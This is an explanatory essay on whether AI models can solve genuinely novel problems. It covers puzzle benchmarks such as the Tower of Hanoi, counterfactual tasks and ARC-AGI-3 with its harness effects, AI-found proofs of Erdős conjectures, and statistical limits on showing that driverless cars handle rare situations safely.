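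Lawsen's second objection is that the full list of moves can exceed a model's output limit. At about 10 tokens per move, the list for n disks needs roughly 10(2ⁿ − 1) tokens. Twelve disks take about 41,000 tokens and thirteen about 82,000, which is over the main models' limit of 64,000. Lawsen concedes that most models failed before nine disks, where the list needs only about 5,000 tokens. He suggests that they stopped early to keep their answers short, and cites an output in which a model wrote that it would stop for this reason. That may explain some failures, but a few such outputs cannot show how many.

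In a small trial, Lawsen instead asked for a computer program that prints the moves for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 nearly always wrote a correct one in under 5,000 tokens. This shows that they could produce the method, a standard exercise in programming courses, but not that they could carry out the 32,767 moves themselves. Shojaee and colleagues had found that even giving models the algorithm did not help them. The two results are compatible because the models had trouble executing the method, and a computer can do that part.

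The dispute also shows that complexity is hard to define. Samiei and colleagues formally define it as the length of the shortest description of a solution, but suggest counting steps in practice. The two measures give different results for the Tower of Hanoi, because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves while the same short program still works. Lawsen points out that each move there is easy to decide, whereas finding the shortest solution in blocks world requires search. Models could therefore manage over 100 moves in one puzzle and fail at a much shorter plan in another.

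All the models in this exchange date from 2025 or earlier, so the problem sizes at which they failed don't show where current models would fail.

### How errors compound

Even a model that knows the method can fail on a long problem through occasional slips. If it gets each step right with probability p, and errors are independent and never corrected, its chance of completing T steps is

P(success) = pᵀ

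At 99% accuracy per step, the chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. At 99.9%, it is about 90%. In the Tower of Hanoi, the number of steps doubles with each disk, so a constant error rate can produce what looks like a sudden collapse:

| Disks | Minimum number of moves | Chance of success at 99.9% per move |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 63 | 94% |
| 8 | 255 | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 2% |

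A fall in accuracy to zero on large puzzles therefore doesn't show that a model has stopped reasoning. But the formula doesn't explain why the models wrote less as they approached that point.

Its assumptions can also fail, which can make its predictions too high or too low. In the Greek-letter task, the model trained on three-step problems solved 99.3% of new three-step problems, or 99.8% accuracy per step. At that rate it should have solved 98% of nine-step problems, but it solved only 79%. Its steps were evidently less reliable in longer problems. Conversely, errors may cluster in a few problems. If a model misreads the rules in 1% of its attempts, gets every step of those wrong and makes no other mistakes, its average accuracy per step is 99%, but it still solves 99% of the problems, however long they are.

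Self-checking breaks the assumption that errors stay uncorrected. Suppose a model makes an error with probability e at each step, then notices and repairs a share d of its errors. If checking never spoils a correct step, the chance of success becomes

P(success) = (1 − e(1 − d))ᵀ

If a model gets 1% of steps wrong and a check catches 90% of those errors, 0.1% of steps remain wrong. The chance of completing 100 steps without an error then rises from 37% to 90%. But if the model repeats the same faulty reasoning when it checks, it catches almost none of the errors, and the extra tokens do little to improve accuracy.

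In the chains of thought that Shojaee and colleagues examined, the models often recovered from mistakes on moderately difficult puzzles, trying several wrong solutions before finding the right one. On harder puzzles, they tended to settle on an early wrong answer and use the rest of their tokens on it.

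## Can models solve problems whose rules or answers are new?

A Tower of Hanoi with twelve disks has the same rules as one with three, so a model that has learned the rules can try to apply them over more moves. But when a rule changes, practice with the old one can make the model do worse, because its habitual answer is now wrong.

### Familiar tasks with one rule changed

Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, took 11 tasks that language models handled well and changed a condition that people normally take for granted. They write a task as

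y = f_w(x)

Here x is the input, y is the right answer and w is the set of assumed conditions, such as counting in tens. Most tests use a new x, but these "counterfactual" tasks use a new w and keep the general method. In one, the model had to run programs in an imaginary version of Python that numbers list items from 1 instead of 0. In another, it had to judge whether a chess opening was legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places. The prompts were zero-shot and stated the changed condition.

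Addition in base 9 shows how small the change can be. Base 9 has only the digits 0 to 8, and the second digit from the right counts nines instead of tens. To add 47 and 36, the model adds 7 and 6, which makes thirteen, or one nine and four ones. It writes 4, carries 1 and adds 4 + 3 + 1 = 8, so the answer is 84. A model that reverts to base 10 writes 83.

A wrong answer might only mean that the model did not follow the instruction, so the researchers added an easier check question, such as which number follows 18 in base 9 (20). GPT-4 usually passed these checks but still did much worse on the changed tasks than on the normal ones. GPT-3.5, Claude and Google's PaLM 2 also did worse, with or without "Let's think step by step". In some cases accuracy on addition fell from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On most of the changed tasks, though, the models did better than chance.

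In addition problems, accuracy depended more on how common the base was than on how close it was to 10. All the models did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. Putting up to 16 solved examples in the prompt narrowed the gap between GPT-4's accuracy in base 10 and in other bases but didn't close it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that some changed tasks may be inherently harder, since base 11 needs an extra digit, and that others may appear in the training data more often than they assumed. Because models that did well on a normal task also tended to do well on its changed version, the researchers place reasoning and reciting on a continuum.

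A similar dispute arose over analogies between strings of letters. If a b c d changes to a b c e, for example, then i j k l would naturally change to i j k m, because the last letter moves one place forward. A team led by the psychologist Taylor Webb had reported that language models could solve many text-based analogies zero-shot.

Critics responded by changing the alphabet. For example, if a prompt gives an alphabet that begins h c t r m b and changes h c t r to h c t m, then c t r m should change to c t r b. A model that uses the ordinary alphabet instead would write c t r n. Hodel and West, in *Response* (2023), tried an invented alphabet and steps of two letters instead of one, and GPT-3 failed on versions that people could solve. Lewis and Mitchell, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024), compared people with three GPT models on rearranged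 alphabets and on alphabets of symbols. People remained accurate while the models got much worse, although the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* that the critics had misunderstood some of the original materials, and that language models can solve the rearranged versions too. The disagreement is partly about how to interpret wrong answers. Solving an analogy in a strange alphabet also requires several look-ups. A model that gets 95% of single look-ups right would easily pass a check question, but it would get four in a row right only 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% of the time, so it could understand the analogy and still give a wrong answer. Even so, the critics showed that the models' skill depended on the material much more than people's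 did.

These experiments tested models from before reasoning models became common. Scores for puzzles in which the prompt doesn't state the rule cover a longer period, up to December 2026.

### Rules that the model has to infer

The AI researcher François Chollet published the first set of these puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019. The ARC Prize Foundation, which he co-founded and which now runs the tests, describes the series in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, each up to 30 by 30 cells. The same unstated rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver must apply it to a new grid. The prompt is few-shot, since the pairs are solved examples, but the rule is supposed to be new.

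ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, uses the same format, but its puzzles need more steps. In a made-up example, the first grid of each pair contains grey shapes with one, two or three holes, and a strip in the corner pairs each number of holes with a colour. In the second grid, shapes that touched the edge are gone, and each remaining shape has the colour that matches its number of holes. The test grid has a strip with different colours. The solver has to notice that the strip is a key, read the new one and apply both rules. People take about 300 seconds on average for an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle and 30 seconds for one from the first set.

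*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that scores on ARC-AGI-1 stayed around or below 20% until 2024. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then reached 87.5%. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that by July 2026 Claude Opus 5 had scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation credits the gains more to reasoning at test time than to larger training runs, because the newest base models without such reasoning still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

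The puzzles may not have been entirely new to the models. *Understanding and Benchmarking Artificial Intelligence* (2025) questioned whether o3's score was a sign of intelligence and proposed a broader benchmark. The foundation later found that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly wrote "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the foundation's prompt represents colours as numbers without saying which is which. The model had evidently learned the colour code from ARC material in its training data.

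The scored puzzles are private, so this is not simple contamination. But a developer can have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the solutions automatically and train on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, a private puzzle may differ little from one the model has practised. The foundation believes something like this has happened, intentionally or not.

Results from the foundation's 2026 contest show how much practice can raise scores. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, up from 24.03% a year earlier. A model with only 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. Such a small model is unlikely to have much general reasoning ability, so training for the format must account for much of its score.

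### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, removes the solved examples as well. The model plays a turn-based game on a 64-by-64 grid. On each turn it can press one of a few keys, click a cell or, in some games, undo its last move. The prompt tells it to win but doesn't include the rules or the goal.

In an invented game of this kind, pressing a key moves a red square. The square turns blue when it crosses a patterned tile. A gate that blocked it while it was red now lets it through, and the level ends. The player learns the goal only by reaching it. The next level might have two gates and two tiles to visit in the right order.

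The designers avoided letters, numbers and conventions such as green for "go". The games use only basic ideas, for example that objects persist, that things fall and that some figures pursue goals, so the new rules consist of familiar parts. To keep the games distinct, the designers checked whether one program could solve two of them and still be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs. If so, the games were probably too similar. There are 25 public games and 110 private ones, which the foundation made harder and deliberately different from the public set.

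The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but a typical person may not solve them all. Ten members of the public tried each game, and a game qualified if at least two of them finished every level on their first encounter. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

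A score depends on the number of actions as well as on success. For each completed level, it is

S = (h / a)²

where a is the number of actions the model took and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who finished that level. A cap limits the credit for beating the baseline. A model that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes five times as many gets 4%, at which point the software stops it.

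Later levels count for more of a game's score. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the total and the last 5/15, so a model that finishes only the first level at human pace scores 6.7% for the game. The best model at the March release, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% across all games, so it must rarely have got past the opening levels.

That figure comes from a revision in April. The original best score was 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The foundation then compared models with the second-best of ten human players instead of the median player.

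Scores then rose very quickly:

| When (2026) | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | – |

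The December figures come from Faisal's article on results that the foundation released that month. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) had reported the 100% score in November.

### What a harness does

A harness is the software between a model and a task. In ARC-AGI-3, it sends the model the current screen, passes the model's action to the game and controls how much of the game's history the model receives each turn. The model's weights are the same with either harness, so the gap between 62.7% and 99.9% comes from how each harness manages that history.

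With the Standard harness, a model can carry forward only the notes it writes in its visible reply. OpenAI examined attempts by GPT-5.6 Sol and found that the software discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. The model therefore had to work out the game again on each turn, with part of the record missing.

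OpenAI turned on two settings that its own products use. One keeps the model's private reasoning between turns, and the other, called compaction, summarises a long conversation instead of cutting off its beginning. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens. The Provider Adapter harness, which the foundation later used for GPT-6 Astra, works the same way.

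ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the results at each level of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it replies:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

If "none" really switches off private reasoning, keeping that reasoning can't explain the jump from 35.2% to 96.7%, so the treatment of the longer history must matter a great deal. Oddly, the model also did better on the Standard harness with no private reasoning than with a little, perhaps because without it the model did more of its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps.

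The two columns are easy to mix up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that news stories, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. On the same harness, the rise was from 7.8% to 62.7%, still a large gain within a few weeks.

A harness can also contain strategies for the games themselves. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game with a harness that Duke University researchers had developed on a few public games. On another game it scored 0% with or without the harness. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet rules out software that contains knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that every customer can use. Astra's 99.9% is a fair result by that criterion and probably the better guide to what the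 model can do in a product, but the Standard figure is better for comparing companies.

### General ability or practice with the format?

Even under fair settings, a model may have practised on similar tasks. ARC Prize attributed Opus 5's jump to stronger logical reasoning. The Decoder points out that Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, so the company could have trained it on similar games, though nobody outside Anthropic has shown that it did.

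The best evidence that Opus 5 had practised on similar games comes from Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. Opus 5 scored 43.4 there, about the same as Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its lead over the earlier Opus 4.8 was much smaller than on ARC-AGI-3. It stated the hidden rules of a game with common mechanics before making a move, but scored below Opus 4.8 in a game that combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on the genre, but he can't tell from his test what Anthropic's data contained, and the contrast between familiar and less familiar rules is based on very few games.

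The contest results also suggest that preparation helps. Tufa Labs built the winning ARC-AGI-3 entry for the contest, and anyone can run it offline. It scored 72.56%, slightly more than GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness. The conditions differ too much for a direct comparison, but a high score evidently doesn't require one of the largest commercial models.

There is also good evidence that Astra learned the games rather than recalling solutions. The scored games are private, though testing models through a company's servers carries a small risk of a leak. ARC Prize found that Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. Astra's notes described each game in a compact notation of its own, with the positions of objects, the rules it had worked out and the next moves in order. A model that only replayed familiar solutions would have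 little use for such notes. Astra can most likely discover rules it has not met, in a type of game where it may have had a lot of practice at doing so.

### Problems that nobody has solved

Models can also be tested on problems that nobody has solved, whereas the designer of a private game knows its solution. The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, left hundreds of questions, many of them still unanswered. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, is a test made up of the 68 conjectures they considered most interesting, all still open in August 2026. Bloom, who runs the main website on Erdős's problems, chose only those whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal if a person found it.

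A model must prove or disprove each of the 68 conjectures in Lean, a programming language in which software checks every step of a proof. It gets one attempt at each, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two, disproving a conjecture about infinite graphs and proving one about the prime factors of sums. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 resolved none. At GPT-6 Astra's success rate, one solution costs roughly $10,000.

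In further attempts, some with bigger budgets, Astra resolved three more. All the attempts together cost over $220,000. One of the extra results concerns a question that Erdős first asked in 1931, aged 18. Take n positive whole numbers, none larger than N, such that every selection from them has a different sum. The numbers 1, 2, 4 and 8 have this property, and so do 3, 5, 6 and 7, which have a smaller maximum. Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ:

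N ≥ c · 2ⁿ, for some constant c > 0

The best earlier construction had brought N down to about 0.22 · 2ⁿ. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fraction, however small, there are sets for which N is less than that fraction of 2ⁿ. The solution cost $405, so it doesn't count towards the official score.

A model can't have memorised the answer to an open problem, but it may still solve the problem with a known method. The models could consult 476,000 mathematics papers offline, and Adamczewski and Bloom warn that everyone may have missed a small change to a known technique that solves a famous problem. The rules of logic also stay the same. A proof may therefore be a new combination of known steps. Earlier experiments gave more reason to expect this than success with a new rule, though such a proof is still far beyond anything in those experiments.

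### Checking other claims

Lean lets readers trust a proof without trusting the model, provided that the formal statement expresses the original question. Bloom reviewed the team's automatically generated statements. Most announcements give less reason for trust. The mathematician Terence Tao, whom Adamczewski and Bloom quote, noted in a 2026 lecture that developers announce successes and not failures. They often leave out the cost and the amount of human help, and it may be unclear how much of a solution was already in the literature.

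Specialists support some of the announced results. Adamczewski and Bloom describe AI solutions to three well-known Erdős problems as a watershed. One is the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the FrontierMath tests, also accepts that result as a significant autonomous contribution (*About FrontierMath*, 2026). Epoch has a second set of open problems whose answers a program can check. It adds a solution to its headline count only after a mathematician has confirmed it. In July 2026, Epoch removed two problems because their programs could not reliably recognise a correct answer.

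For a project called First Proof, mathematicians contributed ten problems that they had solved but never published, and the organisers ran four AI systems on them. Thirty human experts reviewed the 39 submissions double-blind, and at least one solution passed for 7 of the 10 problems. This is good evidence on unpublished problems, although the contributors already knew that a short proof existed for each one.

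Faisal reports that the ARC Prize team also pointed to claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis and about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. He doesn't mention any independent check of these proofs, and an announcement alone is very weak evidence for such major claims.

### Time, danger and second chances

Nothing in an ARC-AGI-3 game moves until the player acts, and the score counts only actions. A model can think before each action for as long as its budget allows, so Astra's lead over the human baseline doesn't measure speed. Astra's best run on the Standard harness cost about $26,000 for 55 games, or about $475 per game, while the foundation paid its human testers about $13 per game before bonuses. The two Erdős solutions in the fixed-budget run took 15 and 16 hours.

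A player learns the rules of a game partly by making moves that fail, and the only penalty is a lower score. The games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and one trial can be enough to learn how something works. ARC Prize itself cautions that the games don't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world.

In mathematics, a failed attempt costs only money. For two of its five conjectures, Astra found a proof in only one of three attempts, and the Lean checker can reject the failures without harm to anyone. A driver who isn't sure whether an object in the lane is an empty bag or a rock can't safely test a guess by hitting it, and can't try again after a crash.

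## Why is open traffic a hard test of novelty?

Nobody can list every situation that occurs in traffic the way they can list the questions on a written test. Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, point to differences in weather, road layout and the behaviour of other road users. The number of possible combinations multiplies with each such feature. If ten features of a scene can each take just five values, there are 5¹⁰ combinations, or nearly ten million. Waymo, an Alphabet company that runs driverless taxis in US cities, acknowledges in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) that it is impossible to find every rare case on the road.

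Other people also react to what the car does. A maths question stays the same while a model works on it, but a pedestrian who sees a car slow down may step into the road. Engineers therefore distinguish open-loop testing, which scores a planned path against a recording, from closed-loop testing, in which the plan changes what happens next. Waymo considers replayed recordings insufficient because the recorded traffic does not respond to the car. Some people create new situations on purpose. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), activists immobilised driverless cars in 2023 by placing traffic cones on their hoods.

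Traffic also leaves little time to reason. At 50 km/h a car covers about 14 metres per second, so it would travel about 140 metres while a model reasoned for ten seconds. In 2021, a rounding error switched off the driving system of a test car from the company Pony.ai, and the car hit a street sign within 2.5 seconds.

A driver can't take back a wrong action, and doing nothing may also be dangerous. When a model refuses a maths problem, the user can rephrase it, but a car that stops in a traffic lane becomes an obstacle. The California State Assembly's paper cites a letter from San Francisco's transport authority about driverless cars that blocked lanes for minutes to hours. In August 2023, cars from the company Cruise got in the way of emergency crews. That October, a hit-and-run driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of another Cruise car, which stopped but then moved again, dragging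 the person 20 feet. Stopping was right after the collision but wrong when it blocked emergency crews, so a car needs to understand the situation to choose safely.

### What miles without a crash can prove

An obvious way to test a driverless car is to drive it a long way and count the failures. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the US research organisation RAND, calculated how far would be enough. If F is the probability of a failure in any one mile, the probability of n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. When this is only 5%, a clean record of n miles is good evidence that the true rate is below F. For a confidence level C, the required distance is

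n = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − F)

At 95% confidence, the numerator is ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small F, the denominator is almost exactly −F, which gives a simple rule:

n ≈ 3 / F, or F ≤ 3 / n

To show that its rate of an event is below 1 per 100 million miles, a fleet must drive about 300 million miles without that event. The US death rate in 2013 was 1.09 per 100 million miles, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate is lower.

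A clean record is the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed to measure a rate to within 20%, and to have an 80% chance of detecting that a car is 20% better than human drivers:

| Aim, at 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match the human rate, with no events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
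| Detect a 20% improvement | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements are harder to detect. A 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

In 2016 these distances looked out of reach, because Google's 55 test cars had driven only about 1.3 million miles. Waymo, which grew out of that project, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, about 50 million of them in the last three months. That total exceeds the distances listed in the table for injuries and crashes. For deaths, it is just short of the first distance and far short of the others. At 50 million miles a quarter, driving 11 billion miles would take more than 50 years.

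The first figure also requires a record with no deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes a crash in September 2025 in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit them. Waymo's comparisons include crashes regardless of fault. With no deaths in 271.3 million miles, the upper bound on the death rate would be 1.10 per 100 million miles. One death raises it to about 1.75, well above the human rate, although the estimated rate would be only 0.37. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* notes that Waymo doesn't yet have enough miles to report fatal crashes separately.

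The calculation also leaves out everything except the miles driven. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a researcher objects that every developer starts with some other evidence of safety, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to it. This reasoning is more realistic, but its conclusion depends heavily on the strength of the earlier evidence, and the researcher concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove. Changing the software or the area of operation can also make old miles less relevant.

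Legal minimums for test driving can screen out a poor system, but they are far too low to show that a good one is safe. Since April 2026, California has required 50,000 test miles with a human driver on board before it allows an ordinary-sized car to drive without one. Even a perfect record over that distance would only show a rate below 6,000 crashes per 100 million miles, which is over 30 times the rate of reported human crashes in the RAND study.

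### How often will something new turn up?

Crash counts show how often a car fails, but not how often it meets something unfamiliar. For that, statisticians have a method that *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces to Alan Turing and Irving Good, who worked at Britain's wartime code-breaking centre, Bletchley Park. The Good–Turing estimate of the probability that the next case is of an unseen kind is

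P(new kind) ≈ N₁ / n

where n is the number of cases so far and N₁ is the number of kinds seen exactly once.

If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events, and 400 kinds of event appear only once, the estimated chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is 400 / 10,000 = 4%. The estimate comes from treating each logged event as if it were the next one. An event would be new to someone who had seen only the other 9,999 if its kind appears nowhere else in the log, which is true of 400 events.

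The 4% is the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind, not the chance of meeting one in the next mile. If a car meets an unusual event every 1,000 miles, it will meet one of a new kind about every 25,000 miles. A fleet that drives 50 million miles a quarter will initially meet about 2,000 of these per quarter. The rate falls as the log grows, if the mix of events stays the same.

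One example of a kind may not be enough for a system to learn from. The same reasoning gives the probability that the next event belongs to a kind seen exactly k times, which *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) explains with coloured balls drawn from an urn:

P(kind seen k times) ≈ (k + 1) · Nₖ₊₁ / n

If 150 kinds appear twice in the log, the next event has a 2 · 150 / 10,000 = 3% chance of belonging to a kind seen only once. Adding the 4% for unseen kinds gives 7% of unusual events for which the fleet has at most one earlier example. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) uses a threshold of this sort to estimate how often a machine-learning system will meet conditions for which it has too few examples.

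With 10,000 independent events, chance is a fairly small problem. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves a lower limit on the error of any such method in the worst case, which here comes to about half a percentage point. The assumptions are a bigger concern:

- **The events are independent.** A citywide power cut may affect hundreds of cars in one evening. The log will then contain that kind of event either hundreds of times or not at all, but hardly ever once, so the estimate can miss it. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco switched off traffic lights and left Waymo cars stopped in the road.
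- **The mix of events stays the same.** A log from Phoenix says little about winter in Minneapolis. Suppose that 10% of next year's unusual events happen in a new city, where half are of unseen kinds. The overall figure is then 0.9 · 4% + 0.1 · 50% = 8.6%, more than double the estimate.
- **People agree on what a kind is.** If "animal on the road" is one kind, few kinds will appear only once. If "brown dog on a wet road at dusk" is a kind, almost every event will be new.

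Repeated checking causes a further problem, because a developer who stops testing as soon as the estimate looks good may have stopped at a lucky moment. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) derived an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on records of AI coding agents, not cars. Their method can also allow for a difference between the test cases and later use, but only if the difference is known. A company about to enter a new city usually doesn't know how unusual events there will differ from those in its tests.

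The estimate also does not measure how dangerous the unseen events will be. Most may be harmless, such as a man in a dinosaur costume on the pavement.

### The curse of rarity

A system may learn little from a dangerous event even when the event has appeared in the data. Liu and Feng call this the curse of rarity. They argue that the main difficulty is that dangerous events are extremely rare and can involve a vast number of variables, whatever the exact shape of the distribution, and that the usual talk of a "long tail" misses this.

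The problem arises from how neural networks learn. At each step, training takes a batch of examples, works out how each one would change the weights, and applies the average. This average estimates the gradient, the direction in which the weights should move. If one moment of driving in a million is dangerous, 99.9% of random batches of 1,000 moments will contain no danger. The safe moments still push the weights in various directions, and this noise can drown out the useful signal from the rare dangerous ones.

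Liu and Feng compare the variance of the gradient estimate when training uses all the data with its variance when only the dangerous events count:

variance (all data) ≥ 10ʳ · variance (dangerous events only)

Here r is the rarity of dangerous events, defined as −log₁₀ of their probability. For events with a probability of one in a million, r is 6, so the variance is at least a million times larger, and training would need a million times as much data for an equally precise estimate. The result assumes that ordinary driving adds only noise, and that this noise is as strong in safe moments as in dangerous ones. The second assumption holds best at the start of training, so the factor of a million is mainly illustrative. The problem also gets worse as the car improves, because a safer car produces fewer dangerous moments to learn from.

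A natural remedy is to train only on dangerous events, but someone has to decide which events count as dangerous. In a 2022 preprint of the article, Liu and Feng warn that the system needs near misses as well as crashes, because near misses show how a crash can be avoided.

Targeted simulation makes such events common. In Liu and Feng's method, dense deep reinforcement learning, a model controls the simulated vehicles around the car and learns to make dangerous manoeuvres. The model trains only on safety-critical moments, which greatly reduces the variance.

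To recover real-world crash rates from such a simulation, engineers can give each result a weight:

weight = real probability of the event / simulated probability of the event

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously once per million miles on real roads but once every 10 miles in the simulator. Each simulated cut-in then gets a weight of 0.000001 / 0.1 = 0.00001. If the tested car crashes in 2% of cut-ins, 10,000 simulated miles produce about 20 crashes, and the weighted rate is 20 · 0.00001 / 10,000, or 2 per 100 million miles. Observing 20 crashes of this kind on real roads would take a billion miles.

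The answer is only as accurate as the simulator and the real-world probability in the numerator, which is hard to estimate for a rare event. Liu and Feng add that many methods can handle only short scenes with few moving objects, and that errors in simulated behaviour can make a car look safer or more dangerous than it is. Waymo reports that closed-loop simulation lets it discover some of the rarest events before its cars encounter them. This is plausible for new combinations of familiar parts, because a simulator can generate many of them. The simulator is much less likely to produce an object or rule missing from both its data and its design.

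### Known and unknown dangers

The international standard ISO 21448, published in 2022, deals with cars that work as designed but whose design is not good enough for the situation. It does not cover faults such as Pony.ai's rounding error, which fall under a different standard, ISO 26262. ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they lead to hazardous behaviour, as in these invented examples:

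| | Known | Unknown |
|---|---|---|
| **Safe** | A ball rolls into the road, and tests show that the car brakes in time | A parade float that nobody thought of, which the car would pass correctly |
| **Unsafe** | Low sun hides a red light from the camera | A mirrored lorry that the car would mistake for an empty road |

Developers can deal with a known unsafe scenario by improving the car or by excluding the scenario from the operational design domain, which means the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions the system is designed for. Unknown unsafe scenarios are harder to deal with because someone has to find them first, through road tests, simulation or analysis. The standard doesn't require developers to find them all, but developers must have good reason to believe that the remaining risk is acceptable.

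A scenario is "unknown" here if the developers are unaware of it, and "novel" if it is absent from the training data. It can be one without being the other. Engineers may know that a tsunami could flood a coastal road without having any footage of one, and the training data may contain a strange vehicle that no engineer has noticed. A car that generalises well can handle scenarios its developers never imagined, so general reasoning could make many unknown scenarios safe before anyone discovers them. The developers would still need evidence that it had done so.

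The Good–Turing estimate covers all unknown events, whether safe or unsafe, so a fleet could meet new kinds of event every day and still be safe. The rule of three covers both known and unknown unsafe events, but only at the rate they occurred on the miles already driven.

### Human drivers as the benchmark

Human drivers also meet situations they have never seen and don't always handle them well. A driverless car could therefore handle novelty imperfectly and still be an improvement. On this view, the fair test is whether it causes less harm than people would on the same roads. A crash rate over millions of miles already reflects any unusual events the cars met, and Waymo reports far fewer injury crashes than its human benchmark.

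This is a good argument about overall safety but a weaker one about novelty, because ordinary situations can account for most crashes. Suppose that human drivers have 100 injury crashes over some distance, 95 in ordinary situations and 5 in unusual ones. A car that prevents 90% of the ordinary crashes but has twice as many crashes in unusual situations would have 9.5 + 10 = 19.5 crashes over the same distance, about 80% fewer than the human drivers.

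The comparison with human drivers also depends on the benchmark. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports the objection that the human average includes old cars and distracted drivers, so the comparison may mainly show the value of automatic emergency braking. The safety researcher Phil Koopman adds that overall figures can understate rare cases and traffic jams. Crash statistics also miss a car that blocks an ambulance without touching it. Nor do they show that a weakness in shared software can stop many cars at once, as happened in the San Francisco power cut, whereas a human driver confused by a dark traffic light affects only one car.

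Comparisons between human and automated drivers lack human data for unusual situations. Waymo bases its human benchmark on police reports and miles driven, and police reports record crashes but not the many strange situations that drivers handled without crashing. Researchers could fill part of this gap by showing people and machines the same unfamiliar scenes.

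## Can a general model understand an unfamiliar road scene?

A driving system trained only on road recordings may have had no examples of a mattress in the lane. The general training data of a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text, probably includes many mattresses, parades and fallen power lines, though few of them in traffic. Researchers hope the model can use this knowledge to interpret a scene that no driving dataset contains. *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts such models with older systems, whose hand-written rules often fail in rare situations. *Qwen-Drive-1.0* (2026), which presents a driving model from Alibaba's Qwen team, also treats general knowledge as important for rare situations.

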